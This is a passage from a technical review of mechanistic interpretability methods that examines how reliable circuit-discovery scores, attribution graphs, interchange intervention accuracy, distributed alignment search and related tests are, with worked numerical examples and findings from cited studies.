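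Later work reports higher scores. *CLT-Forge* (2026), an open-source library, gets about 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. The models and prompts differ from Anthropic's, whose prompts deliberately excluded easy predictions, so the comparison doesn't show that the method has improved. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) makes a more controlled comparison on Qwen3-8B. It lets the transcoder divide a fixed number of active latents among the layers for each token. The transcoder concentrated them in the middle layers, which are hardest to reproduce, and both scores rose. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) defines the scores differently. It uses versions from Neuronpedia, a site for exploring latents, that credit only latents the researcher has placed in a labelled group.

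A graph can get a perfect replacement score without being interpretable. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, note that a graph made from all of a model's own MLP neurons has a score of 1, because the neurons reproduce the MLPs exactly. A fair comparison of neurons and transcoders must hold the number of active units fixed. At 10 to 100 units per token, Google's Gemma Scope transcoders scored higher than the most active neurons, but a group of TopK transcoders did not.

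A transcoder graph may also be partly a neuron graph, at least in late layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski examined 13 public transcoders and found many latents whose input and output directions both closely match those of a single neuron. In all but one of the transcoders, such latents made up at least 40% of the graph's nodes in the last third of the layers.

Ameisen and colleagues ablated latents in the original model to test whether it works as the graph describes, which neither score measures. The influence of one latent on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect measured by ablation. When they made the same change in the graph's version of the model and in the original, the results were similar one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8) but diverged further in later layers.

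Both scores also exclude how the model computes its attention patterns, because these are held fixed. Given "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku predicts "Sally". The model attends to the earlier "Sally" because that word also follows "Aunt". The graph traces the prediction to the earlier "Sally" but can't show why the model attended to it. This omission doesn't lower either score, so a graph can score well even when it leaves out the main step.

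## Repeatability and ranking tests of circuit scores

Researchers use a faithfulness score to evaluate a circuit they have already found. The score doesn't show whether the same method would find that circuit again from other prompts, or whether a circuit with a better score is a better explanation. Several studies from 2026 tested both questions.

### How much effects vary between prompts

Méloux and colleagues measured the exact effect of patching each connection in GPT-2 small, one prompt at a time. They used the indirect-object task and the Greater-Than task, in which the model must complete a date range with a later year. For a typical connection, the standard deviation across prompts was about half the mean. Estimates from edge attribution patching (EAP) varied more, and their standard deviation often exceeded the mean.

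Averaging over many prompts removes much of this variation, but not enough to settle which connections belong in a circuit. Suppose a connection's EAP scores have a mean of 0.50 and a standard deviation of 0.50. Over 100 prompts, the standard error of the average is 0.05. This is small enough to rank the connection reliably above one with a mean of 0.10, but not below one with a mean of 0.52. Every circuit needs a cut-off, and connections near it can move in or out of the circuit when the prompts change.

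### Circuits from resampled prompts

Méloux and colleagues compared the circuits that EAP-IG found in 100 resampled datasets for each combination of model and task. The average Jaccard index was 0.561. Two circuits of 100 connections each would have about that index if they shared 72 connections, since 72/(200 − 72) = 0.56.

The average hides large differences. Each cell below gives the Jaccard index, followed by the share of prompts on which the circuits answered differently from the full model:

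| Model | Greater-Than | Indirect objects | Subject–verb agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Not reported | 0.67, 11% | 1.00, 8% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.42, 21% | 0.39, 66% | 0.66, 80% |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 0.33, 21% | 0.34, 69% | 0.69, 75% |

Méloux and colleagues propose calling a circuit stable only if its average Jaccard index exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. They describe this threshold as tentative and say that the field needs to discuss it. Only GPT-2 small on subject–verb agreement meets the threshold, and its circuit had a single connection under nearly all the settings they tried, so very little could vary.

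Many of the unstable circuits were also poor explanations. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the indirect-object circuits found under different settings had 3 to 12 connections and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of prompts. A single change also moves the Jaccard index a lot in circuits this small. For example, replacing one of six connections lowers it from 1 to 5/7, or 0.71. These results are a good reason to distrust the procedure as people commonly run it, but they are weaker evidence that larger, more faithful circuits are also unstable.

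The average index rose to 0.790 when the team generated new datasets instead of resampling an existing one. Sampling alone can't easily explain this rise, since two fresh samples should differ about as much as two resampled ones of the same size. The experiments probably differed in some other way. For Llama-3.2-1B on indirect objects, the circuits' disagreement with the model also fell from 66% to 15%.

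*Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Seth, Gosalia and colleagues, 2026) describes circuits from EAP, EAP-IG and a related method as highly stable across resamples. The toolkit stores scores for nodes or neurons, not connections, which may explain part of the disagreement, since two circuits can contain the same heads but connect them differently. It also reports the rank correlation between two sets of scores, which needs no cut-off and so isn't affected by components near a cut-off swapping in and out of the circuit.

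### Settings and non-identifiability

The choice of settings can change a circuit more than the choice of prompts does. Méloux and colleagues found a circuit of 28 connections for the Greater-Than task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. They then combined scores across prompts by median instead of sum, and replaced activations with counterfactual values instead of averages. The new circuit had 10 connections and shared only three with the first, a Jaccard index of 0.086.

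The index is that low partly because the two circuits differ in size. Even if the larger circuit had contained all 10 connections of the smaller one, the index would have been only 10/28 = 0.36. Changing the replacement values alone gave a circuit of 16 connections and an index of 0.571, which equals 16/28, so the larger circuit must contain all 16. A Jaccard index of 0.571 can therefore come from two circuits that each have many connections the other lacks, or from two that differ only in how many connections they include.

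The circuits that shared three connections disagreed with the full model on 20% and 19% of prompts, so they were about equally good by that measure. This is consistent with non-identifiability, where the evidence can't single out one circuit from its rivals, even with unlimited prompts. Méloux and colleagues distinguish this from instability, where a method returns different circuits when the data or settings change. Instability can result from non-identifiability, but also from a small sample or a poor approximation, both of which researchers could fix.

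High stability doesn't rule out non-identifiability. With unlimited prompts, a deterministic method would return the same circuit every time, even if a completely different circuit scored just as well.

Some connections recurred across the 330 Greater-Than circuits that the team found in GPT-2 small by varying many choices at once. Only 464 of the model's 32,491 possible connections ever appeared, 94 of them in at least 30% of the circuits and only a handful in more than 80%. The Jaccard index gives every connection equal weight, so it can't distinguish a circuit with a stable core and other connections that change from one that changes throughout.

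### Conductance

Wu, Tonin and Cevher (2026), in *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs*, traced some of the instability to the way EAP-IG averages gradients over blends of the counterfactual and original prompts. Let a_k be one coordinate of a connection's activation at blend k, and g_k the gradient of the output with respect to it. With K steps, the two scores are:

EAP-IG = (a_K − a_0) × average of g_k

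conductance = Σ g_k × (a_{k+1} − a_k)

EAP-IG multiplies the average gradient by the total change in activation, while conductance multiplies the gradient at each step by the change in activation at that step and sums the results. Suppose the activation rises from 0 to 9 in the first step, where the gradient is 0, and from 9 to 10 in the second, where the gradient is 1. The output rises by 1. EAP-IG gives 10 × 0.5 = 5, because it assumes that half of the change happened where the gradient was 1. Conductance gives 0 × 9 + 1 × 1 = 1.

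Wu and colleagues prove that if the output is a sum of separate branches, conductance ranks the branches by how much each one changes the output, whereas integrated gradients can rank a weaker branch first. In a transformer, later layers respond to earlier ones, so the output isn't such a sum. The theorem therefore supports conductance but doesn't guarantee that it gives the right ranking.

They tested the method on two GPT-2 and two Pythia models, with the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues. For each sentence template, they drew four samples of 1,000 prompts and compared the circuits from each pair of samples. Conductance gave a Jaccard index at least as high as EAP-IG's, and often higher, with no consistent difference in faithfulness. This improvement addresses only part of the original criticism, because a better formula reduces the noise that the estimate adds, but exact effects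 would still vary from prompt to prompt.

### Templates and paraphrases

The two teams' results on rewording prompts seem to conflict. Wu and colleagues report almost no overlap between circuits for some sentence templates, while Méloux and colleagues report an average Jaccard index of 0.799 when they paraphrased the prompts. Three differences between the experiments could explain the discrepancy.

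The two results cover different tasks. The near-zero overlap comes from subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, a task that the paraphrasing test left out because its prompts were so simple. The 0.799 is an average over the indirect-object and Greater-Than tasks.

The changes to the prompts also differ in kind, because a change of template can alter grammatical relations that a paraphrase usually preserves. One agreement template produces "The senators like to watch television shows and", where the next verb must agree with the first noun. Another produces "The teachers the parent", where it must agree with the second. A person would call both subject–verb agreement, but the model has to find the relevant noun in a different place.

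The third difference, probably the most important, is that Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged the scores over a dataset before choosing a circuit. Wu and colleagues' circuits fell into two groups of templates, with substantial overlap inside each group and almost none between them. The overlap inside the groups shows that noise in single-prompt scores can't be the whole explanation. If different prompts rely on different connections, a circuit chosen from averaged scores can include some from each, and may change little when the wording does.

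Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) show in *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* that averaging can combine mechanisms in this way. They ran EAP-IG on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with a dataset of half addition and half entity-binding problems, which ask what a particular box contains. The mixed circuit had a faithfulness of 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding. The circuits for the separate tasks barely worked on each other's prompts, with the addition circuit scoring −0.17 on entity binding and the entity-binding circuit scoring 0.12 on addition. Of the connections in the mixed circuit, 28% were in both separate circuits, 15% only in the addition circuit, 55% only in the entity-binding circuit and 2% in neither. High faithfulness on a dataset is therefore weak evidence that the model handles every prompt in it the same way.

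They also built variants of single tasks, changing the complexity, syntax or subject matter, and found one circuit per variant. This design lies between the other two, because it averages over prompts but keeps the variants apart. Its overlaps lie between theirs as well:

| How well the two circuits worked on each other's prompts | Pairs of variants | Median Jaccard index |
|---|---|---|
| Both transferred | 43 | 0.54 |
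| Only one transferred | 86 | 0.55 |
| Neither transferred | 7 | 0.45 |

Each circuit contained 5% of the model's connections. Two random circuits of that size would have an index of about 0.03, so all these overlaps are far above chance. But overlap is a poor guide to whether a circuit transfers, because pairs that transferred in both directions overlapped no more than pairs that transferred in only one. The best test of whether two circuits are interchangeable is to try each on the other's prompts.

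Wu and colleagues tested two circuits on the prompt "The teachers the parent": the prompt's own circuit and one from a sentence about senators. The two circuits had a Jaccard index of 0.126. The full model gave the right verb forms 12 percentage points more probability than the wrong ones. With the prompt's own circuit, the difference was 7 points. With the circuit from the senators sentence, the wrong forms got 22 points more probability than the right ones.

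They conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable, since people can express a task in unlimited ways. The evidence doesn't fully support this, because many templates shared much of their circuitry. Rai and colleagues suggest the more practical approach of clustering the prompts by their attribution scores and then finding a circuit for each cluster.

Training a model to have mostly zero weights doesn't seem to merge the circuits for different templates. Wu and colleagues examined the sparse code models of Gao and colleagues on the task of closing a string with the right quotation mark. When circuits contained about 5% of connections, the average overlap between templates' circuits was 0.31 in a sparse model and 0.37 in a dense model with similar loss.

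### Extreme scores on single prompts

A circuit that is faithful on average can score terribly on individual prompts, as Miller and colleagues found. Wu and colleagues present evidence that the worst cases come mainly from dividing by a small effect in the full model. Their measure is:

unfaithfulness = |1 − Q_circuit ÷ Q_model|

Q is the change in preference for the right answer between the counterfactual prompt and the original one.

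In GPT-2 small, prompts with a small Q_model had the highest unfaithfulness, even though the gap between circuit and model before division tended to be smaller on those prompts. For one prompt, unfaithfulness was 0.27 in a circuit with 31 connections and around 80 in a larger circuit. The same pattern appeared when the team found a separate circuit for every prompt, so a mismatch between an average circuit and an unusual prompt can't be the main cause.

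Division is only part of the reason. When the model has a strong preference, its most important connections contribute much more than usual, while the minor ones contribute about the same. The minor connections that a circuit leaves out therefore account for a larger share of a weak preference. Wu and colleagues consider this largely benign and recommend averaging over prompts before dividing. That is sensible for a summary score, but a circuit that misses most of a weak preference has still failed to explain it, so a researcher who cares about borderline cases needs to look at them separately.

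### Does the better score go to the better circuit?

A perfectly repeatable score could still rank the wrong circuit higher. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (Geng, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested this by comparing pairs of circuits of equal size. The comparisons covered four tasks with published circuits, including indirect object identification and Greater-Than, and ten tasks from InterpBench, a set of small transformers whose internal mechanisms are known.

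For each circuit they computed two numbers:

- Faithfulness is the KL divergence between the outputs of the circuit and the full model, with its sign reversed so that higher is better.
- Agreement is the share of new prompts on which the circuit gives the same answer as the full model. For Greater-Than, it is the share on which the circuit gives a valid later year.

A reversal occurs when the circuit with higher faithfulness has lower agreement. The table shows how often this happened between circuits from the same search method on the four published tasks. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes, and Edge-SP learns which connections to keep. The columns differ in what replaced the activations outside the circuit when the team measured faithfulness:

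| Search method | Values from other prompts | Average agreement lost | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAP | 15.9% | 1.8 points | 23.1% | 44.1% |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% | 1.1 points | 46.2% | 37.6% |
| ACDC | 20.6% | 0.9 points | 25.2% | 39.9% |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% | 2.0 points | 18.8% | 42.9% |

The third column gives the average loss among the reversals in the second column. On InterpBench, with values from other prompts, the methods' rates ranged from 2.5% to 16.2%.

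Geng and colleagues blame what they call context distortion. The components inside a circuit still receive inputs from outside it, and replacing those inputs makes them compute under unusual conditions. A circuit may then score well because it still works with the replaced inputs, rather than because it contains the mechanism the model normally uses.

The reversals in the second column are weak evidence for this. Many of the circuits were nearly tied, and the agreement score used only 100 prompts with three sets of replacement values each. On a task with one answer per prompt, a loss of 1.1 points is therefore about three answers out of 300. If two circuits were equally good, chance alone would reverse their order about half the time, ignoring exact ties.

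The two scores also measure different things. Suppose the full model gives "Mary" a probability of 0.51 and "John" 0.49. A circuit that gives them 0.49 and 0.51 has a KL divergence of only 0.0008 nats but gets the answer wrong. Another that gives them 0.95 and 0.05 gets the answer right, but its divergence is 0.80 nats. Preferring the first circuit isn't obviously a mistake.

The yardstick also doesn't show how a circuit behaves in the model's normal context, because the team replaced the activations outside the circuit with values from other prompts when measuring agreement. Both scores in the second column use the same kind of replacement, so a difference in replacement can't explain why they disagree. The other columns show that the ranking depends on the replacement, but the comparison favours values from other prompts because the yardstick uses them too.

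The InterpBench models provide firmer evidence against replacing activations with zeros, because their mechanisms are known. Geng and colleagues swapped some components of each known circuit for others, keeping its size fixed. On one task, the altered circuit scored better on faithfulness than the correct one in 71.7% of comparisons with zeros, but in 1.1% with values from other prompts. Where the altered circuit scored better with zeros, it agreed with the model's answers 61 percentage points less often than the correct circuit, on average.

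The team also tried to undo reversals directly. They selected 100 reversals in which the loss was at least 0.5 points and the wrong ranking recurred on a second set of prompts. For each, they tried up to 50 random selections of activations outside the circuits, restoring those activations to their normal values. In 96 cases, at least one selection corrected the ranking on both sets of prompts. In 60 cases, restoring the inputs of about 5% of the eligible components, usually a single component, was enough.

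This shows that the context can determine which circuit ranks higher. It is less clear that the context caused the original mistakes, because a search with 50 attempts has many chances to succeed. Testing how often the same search overturns correct rankings would help settle this. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that restored activations can also carry information the circuit would not have computed, so they offer the procedure as a diagnostic, not as a new score.

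### Heads, connections and ties

Researchers also use overlap to test whether two models share a circuit. Sheng and Fu (July 2026) showed in *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* that the answer can depend even on how a program orders tied scores. They trained transformers to predict the next step of short logical proofs in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They compared a dense model with one in which 75% of the weights were zero.

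Their main comparison took the ten highest-ranked items from each model's circuit, on problems that both models solved:

| Items compared | Jaccard index |
|---|---|
| Attention heads, ties broken by the heads' numbering | 0.666 |
| Attention heads, ties broken at random | 0.028 |
| Groups of connections | 0.163 |
| Groups of connections, random baseline | 0.155 |

The models share about eight of their ten most important heads according to the first row and almost none according to the second, although both rows use the same circuits and scores. The results differ because many heads had the same score, and sorting tied heads by number tended to choose the same ones in both models. If the same 30 heads tied for ten places in each model, sorting by number would give an index of 1. Choosing at random would give about 3.3 heads in common, for an index of about 0.2.

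The connections give no good evidence of a shared circuit either, because their overlap was not significantly above the random baseline. A separate analysis scored individual weights and had no ties at the cut-off. Its index for heads was 0.006, compared with 0.005 for random choice.

A high index can be just as uninformative without a baseline. When Sheng and Fu repeated the search on a single model, the groups of connections overlapped by 0.78 to 0.80. That is close to the threshold of 0.8 that Méloux and colleagues suggest for a stable circuit, but random selections of the same size in the sparse model reached 0.75 to 0.77. A fixed threshold therefore can't replace a comparison with chance. Sheng and Fu recommend that researchers report the random baseline, the rule for breaking ties, the type of circuit and the level at which they compare it.

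### Hypothesis tests and false positives

Chance can also produce an apparent circuit in a single search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* showed that a standard analysis can find apparent structure in a network with random weights. The same error can occur many times in a search for circuits, because the search tests many connections. If none of GPT-2 small's 32,491 connections affected a behaviour, a test with a false-positive rate of 5% would still select about 1,600 of them.

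One safeguard is to compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size. Seth and colleagues include this in their toolkit as a z-score:

z = (circuit's score − average score of random circuits) ÷ standard deviation of random circuits' scores

If a circuit has a logit difference of 3.1 and random circuits average 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.5, the circuit's z-score is 5.8. But random circuits are easy to beat if the researcher uses the same prompts to choose and test the circuit. The search picks connections that look important on those prompts, including some that do so by luck, while the random circuits aren't selected this way. Testing on new prompts removes this bias.

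The dead-salmon argument is a reason to repeat the whole circuit search on a randomised copy of the network. Faithfulness ratios are awkward to use in this test, because a random network gives "Mary" and "John" almost equal logits, so the ratio would divide by a number close to zero. Comparing the raw logit differences avoids that problem.

In *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024) developed formal tests of whether a circuit preserves the model's behaviour, whether the behaviour is localised in the circuit, and whether the circuit is minimal. They applied the tests to six circuits from earlier research. Synthetic circuits, which researchers had built into a model by hand, matched these three properties well. This result is a check on the tests, since a test that rejected a circuit known to be correct would be too strict. Circuits discovered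 in transformers met the criteria to varying degrees.

As Méloux and colleagues point out, such tests start from a given circuit. A circuit could pass even if several others would also pass, or if the same search would not find it again from a new sample of prompts.

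## Scores for how well a network matches a proposed algorithm

A circuit identifies the parts of a network that produce a behaviour, but not what each part computes. Researchers can test an explanation of the computation by writing it as an algorithm, changing one step, making the corresponding change in the network, and checking whether both give the same new answer. They call this approach causal abstraction.

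### Swapping a carry

Mueller and colleagues use causal abstraction in the second track of MIB, which tests methods for locating variables instead of circuits. One of their tasks is two-digit addition. The proposed algorithm is a small causal model, meaning a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others:

carry = 1 if the ones digits add up to 10 or more, otherwise 0

last digit of the answer = last digit of the sum of the ones digits

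remaining digits = sum of the tens digits + carry

For 17 + 25, the ones digits add up to 12, so the carry is 1 and the answer is 42. The test has four steps:

1. Choose a part of the network that might hold the carry, such as two directions in the residual stream at the second number.
2. Take the carry from a counterfactual prompt, 30 + 47, where it is 0. Rerun the algorithm on 17 + 25 with this carry. The tens digit becomes 1 + 2 + 0 = 3, so the answer changes from 42 to 32.
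3. Run the network on 17 + 25 and patch the chosen part with its activations from 30 + 47.
4. Check whether the network also answers 32.

The network is unlikely to produce 32 by accident, because 32 is not the correct answer to either problem. If the chosen part played no role, the answer would stay at 42. If it held the entire answer, the network would give 77, and if it held both the last digit and the carry, the network would give 37.

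This kind of swap is an interchange intervention. Interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the score over many pairs of prompts:

IIA = pairs on which the network and the algorithm agree after the swap ÷ all pairs

An IIA of 100% means the algorithm predicts the network's answer for every swap tested. The chance level depends on the task and is about 50% when two answers are equally common.

The choice in step 1 is called an alignment. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) describes a strict version in which each variable of the algorithm has its own block of the network's variables, and no two blocks overlap. Without such an alignment, agreement under interventions doesn't establish where the network represents each variable.

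*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) adopts three conditions for a part of a system to represent a property: the part carries information about the property, the system uses that information, and the part can misrepresent the property. A probe tests only the first. The carry swap used to measure IIA also tests the other two, because it makes the network process 7 + 5 as a sum without a carry and checks whether the answer is wrong in the predicted way.

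### Distributed alignment search

A variable rarely occupies its own set of neurons. Atticus Geiger and colleagues trained a small network to judge whether two pairs of objects match, meaning that the two objects within a pair are identical in both pairs or different in both. The natural algorithm compares the objects in each pair and then compares the two results. According to *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, the team could not align this algorithm with sets of neurons, but could after rotating a layer's activations.

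Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns the rotation. The researcher chooses a layer, a token position and the number of directions to swap. For a single direction v of length one, the swap is:

h_new = h_base + [(h_counterfactual − h_base) · v] v

Suppose the base activation is (3, 1), the counterfactual activation is (1, 5) and v is (0.6, 0.8). The coordinates along v are 2.6 and 4.6, so the swap adds 2 × (0.6, 0.8) to the base activation and gives (4.2, 2.6). The new vector has the counterfactual's coordinate along v and keeps the base's coordinate perpendicular to v.

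Training adjusts v to minimise the average of −log p, where p is the probability the network gives to the algorithm's answer after the swap. The network's weights stay fixed. DAS optimises nearly the same thing that IIA measures, so researchers must compute IIA on pairs they did not use for training.

### The variable track of MIB

The benchmark compares DAS with methods that choose from a ready-made set of units. These units are single coordinates of the activation vector (which the benchmark calls neurons), principal components, or SAE latents. For each set, a learned mask decides which units to swap. The simplest baseline swaps the whole vector. The table gives IIA for three variables in Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses:

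| Units swapped | Carry in addition | Position of the right option | Continent of a city |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS directions | 54% (65%) | 77% (91%) | 75% (83%) |
| Single coordinates | 47% (58%) | 66% (73%) | 68% (80%) |
| Principal components | 37% (56%) | 53% (74%) | 62% (74%) |
| SAE latents | 38% (55%) | 58% (65%) | 64% (72%) |
| Whole vector | 35% (45%) | 46% (68%) | 53% (62%) |

The second variable comes from simple multiple-choice questions about colours, and the third from RAVEL. DAS does best, as expected, because it is the only method that fits its directions to the algorithm. SAE latents do no better than single coordinates. The comparison covers only variables that a researcher already has in mind, so it doesn't test whether SAEs help discover unexpected ones.

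The whole vector is a poor unit to swap because swapping it moves everything at once, so it can't separate the position of the right answer from its letter in the multiple-choice task. For example, the right option might be the fourth, D, in the base prompt and the second, X, in a counterfactual prompt whose options are W to Z. Importing the position should make the network answer B, while importing the letter should make it answer X. At the best layer, swapping the whole vector gave the predicted answer every time for the letter but only 68% of the time for the position.

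The carry scores are weaker than they look. Half of the test pairs are random, and the carries differ in only about half of those. The other half are designed so that the carry always differs. A swap that did nothing would therefore score about 25%. One designed pair is 17 + 75 and 11 + 71. Importing the carry from the second problem should change the first answer from 92 to 82, but 82 is also the answer to the second problem, so copying the whole answer would pass. If the other designed pairs share this property, copying answers would score about 50% without isolating a carry. The DAS average of 54% is barely above that, although the best layer's 65% is harder to dismiss.

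Mueller and colleagues find only faint signs of a carry variable in Llama and none in Gemma-2, where the scores are at chance. Llama's tokenizer encodes a two-digit number as one token, while Gemma's encodes each digit separately, which may explain the difference. The researchers suggest that these models may have no carry variable, or that they may encode it in a form that no set of directions captures. A low interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is consistent with either explanation.

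One team in the 2025 shared task tested the second possibility by adding non-linear functions to DAS. One version passes the activations through a small neural network during training, and the other applies only a simple squashing function. Arad and colleagues report that the simpler version raised average IIA in Llama-3.1 from 75% to 84% for a city's continent, from 58% to 70% for its country and from 63% to 72% for its language. The version with the small network did about equally well on these. Gains on multiple-choice questions were at most 4 points. On the carry, the simpler version scored 53%, so this attempt gave no sign of a hidden non-linear carry. Arad and colleagues warn that such a method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and call for more controls.

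### Normally inactive pathways

Even a single direction can pass the test without being part of the normal computation. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, demonstrate this with a network that copies its input x to its output through three hidden units:

h = (x, 0, x)

output = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃ = x

Only the third unit carries information from the input to the output. The first is disconnected, because it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, because it is always 0 but would affect the output if it changed.

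Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and replaces the hidden vector's component along (1, 1, 0)/√2 with its value from a run on 5. The hidden vector changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. Swapping h₃ instead would give the same output. The swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 changes the output by taking information about the input from the disconnected unit, h₁, and writing it into the dormant unit, h₂.

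They looked for the same effect in GPT-2 small on the indirect-object task. The variable was whether the right name comes first or second in the sentence, and the swap should make the model prefer the wrong name. They used DAS to find one direction in the neurons of the layer 8 MLP and another in the residual stream after that layer. Wang and colleagues had found that this MLP contributes little to the task. In the table, removing 100% of the logit difference gives the two names equal logits, and removing more gives the wrong name the higher logit.

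| Part swapped | Logit difference removed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| MLP: DAS direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| MLP: only the part of it that affects the output | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| MLP: all neurons | −8% | 0.0% |
| Residual stream: DAS direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Residual stream: only the part that Name Movers read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Residual stream: whole vector | 123.6% | 54.8% |

The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations are disconnected, meaning they have no effect on its output. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, while the direction in the residual stream keeps nearly all of its effect. The team found an even stronger direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, which suggests that the effect depends little on what the MLP has learned.

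Makelov and colleagues' explanation also accounts for Hase and colleagues' finding that editing a fact works at many layers, regardless of where causal tracing locates the fact. In the middle layers of GPT-2 XL, a ROME edit is nearly equivalent to an intervention along one direction, so it can succeed through a dormant pathway in a layer that doesn't store the fact. Makelov and colleagues recommend using DAS on the residual stream, which every component must write to, and using other methods to check what the direction does.

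Several of the researchers who developed DAS replied. Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and make three main criticisms:

- The test for disconnected parts also rejects good directions. In the three-unit network, they calculate that swapping only the connected part of h₃ changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.
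- An IIA of 4.2% is a failure to find anything. The percentage of the logit difference removed hides this, because it would be about 50% if the right name's probability fell from 0.505 to 0.5025, with no change in the answer.
- In a further experiment on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Such a direction can simply return the counterfactual prompt's answer, and it probably wouldn't work for other facts.

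In the first criticism's calculation, the connected part is shorter than length one. Scaling it to length one, as an ordinary swap requires, gives an output of 5, so the good direction passes after all. The direction through the dormant unit also passes, so the test can't distinguish the two in a network with a single output. Makelov and colleagues concede that the distinction is artificial in this network, because rotating the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two directions. They argue that real models are different because attention heads and MLPs are natural boundaries that a rotation should not cross.

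The second criticism is right about IIA but understates the effect. Removing 46.7% of GPT-2's average logit difference lowers the odds in favour of the right name from about 33 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that several components often share a signal, so a component that shifts the logit difference by half is important even if it can't change the answer alone.

The two teams largely agree on where the name's position is represented. Wu and colleagues also found an IIA of about 4% in the MLP and 70% in the residual stream. IIA was 11% before layer 8, 48% for the output of the layer's attention heads and 69% after the layer, so attention supplies most of the information. No single head scored above zero. The dispute matters most for researchers who judge a direction by a partial change in the logits, since the dormant pathway in the MLP had little effect on IIA.

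### Unrestricted alignment maps

DAS uses rotations, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires this. A researcher could use any reversible function to convert activations into new variables, swap some of them and convert back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that with no restriction on this function, any algorithm for a task matches any network perfectly, provided that:

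- the set of possible inputs is countable, as it is for text;
- no two inputs produce the same activations in any layer;
- in every layer, some activation vector would produce each possible output;
- the network has enough layers and neurons to fit the algorithm's steps in order;
- the network solves the task.

The second and third assumptions make the result possible. If every input has its own activation vector, a sufficiently complicated function can identify the input from the activations and compute the algorithm's variable. After the swap, the function can output an activation vector that makes the network give the algorithm's answer. The researcher then attributes to the network a computation that the function performed.

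The theorem guarantees only that such a function exists, so they also tested whether training can find one. On the task with two pairs of objects, rotations gave a much lower IIA in the third layer of a small network than in earlier layers. A non-linear function gave nearly perfect IIA in every layer, so the drop with rotations may not show where the variables are. IIA with a non-linear function also exceeded 80% in a network with random weights.

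They then tested Pythia language models on the indirect-object task. The proposed algorithm checks whether the names occur in the order ABAB or ABBA and answers accordingly. Non-linear functions gave an IIA of 100% in untrained models of every size from 31 to 410 million parameters, although none of these models can do the task and the two smallest never learn it. The theorem doesn't cover this case because its last assumption fails, so the problem also occurs in practice outside the conditions of the proof.

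The results also suggest two safeguards, restricting the function and testing it on new material. In the largest Pythia model, IIA with rotations rose during training roughly as the model learned the task, while an eight-layer non-linear function scored nearly 100% throughout. The non-linear function's IIA was low when the training and test prompts shared no names, so it had depended on particular names.

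*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* avoids the trivial result by defining implementation relative to a suitable class of functions, which the researcher must choose. It notes that, as of 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model that encodes a causal variable non-linearly, although small recurrent networks do. That supports using rotations by default. However, Sutter and colleagues cite growing evidence that some concepts have non-linear encodings, which a search restricted to rotations could miss. They compare the problem to the older debate about how powerful a probe should be, which researchers never settled, and recommend deciding case by case.

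### Wrong algorithms that pass with linear maps

Restricting the function to linear maps doesn't remove the problem entirely. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model that correctly chooses between "is" and "are", and add one neuron to it. The neuron records the subject's gender and has no outgoing connections, so it can't affect the model's behaviour. A swap can still make gender appear to control the verb.

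Suppose the new neuron's activation is −2 for "man" and 2 for "woman", and the activation along the model's own number direction is −1 for singular and 1 for plural. "The man next to the counter" then has the activations (−2, −1), and the same phrase with "woman" has (2, −1). Replacing the first vector's component along (1, 1)/√2 with the second's gives (0, 1). The second coordinate is now plural, so the model outputs "are", as the false algorithm "men take *is* and women take *are*" predicts.

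This case differs from the dormant pathway because the model normally uses the number direction and the swap joins two unrelated concepts. An unaltered run would show that this algorithm is wrong, since the model still writes "is" after "woman", but it would not detect a wrong algorithm that gives the right answers on ordinary prompts. Using linear maps slightly more flexible than rotations, they found such spurious features in trained models on grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. They conclude that a faithful explanation must match the model under interventions, but that such a match does not guarantee the explanation is faithful.

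### Causal scrubbing

Lawrence Chan and colleagues introduced causal scrubbing in 2022 as another way to test a complete hypothesis about a network. It changes everything that shouldn't matter under the hypothesis and checks that the network performs as well as before, whereas an interchange intervention checks whether changing something that should matter produces the predicted new answer.

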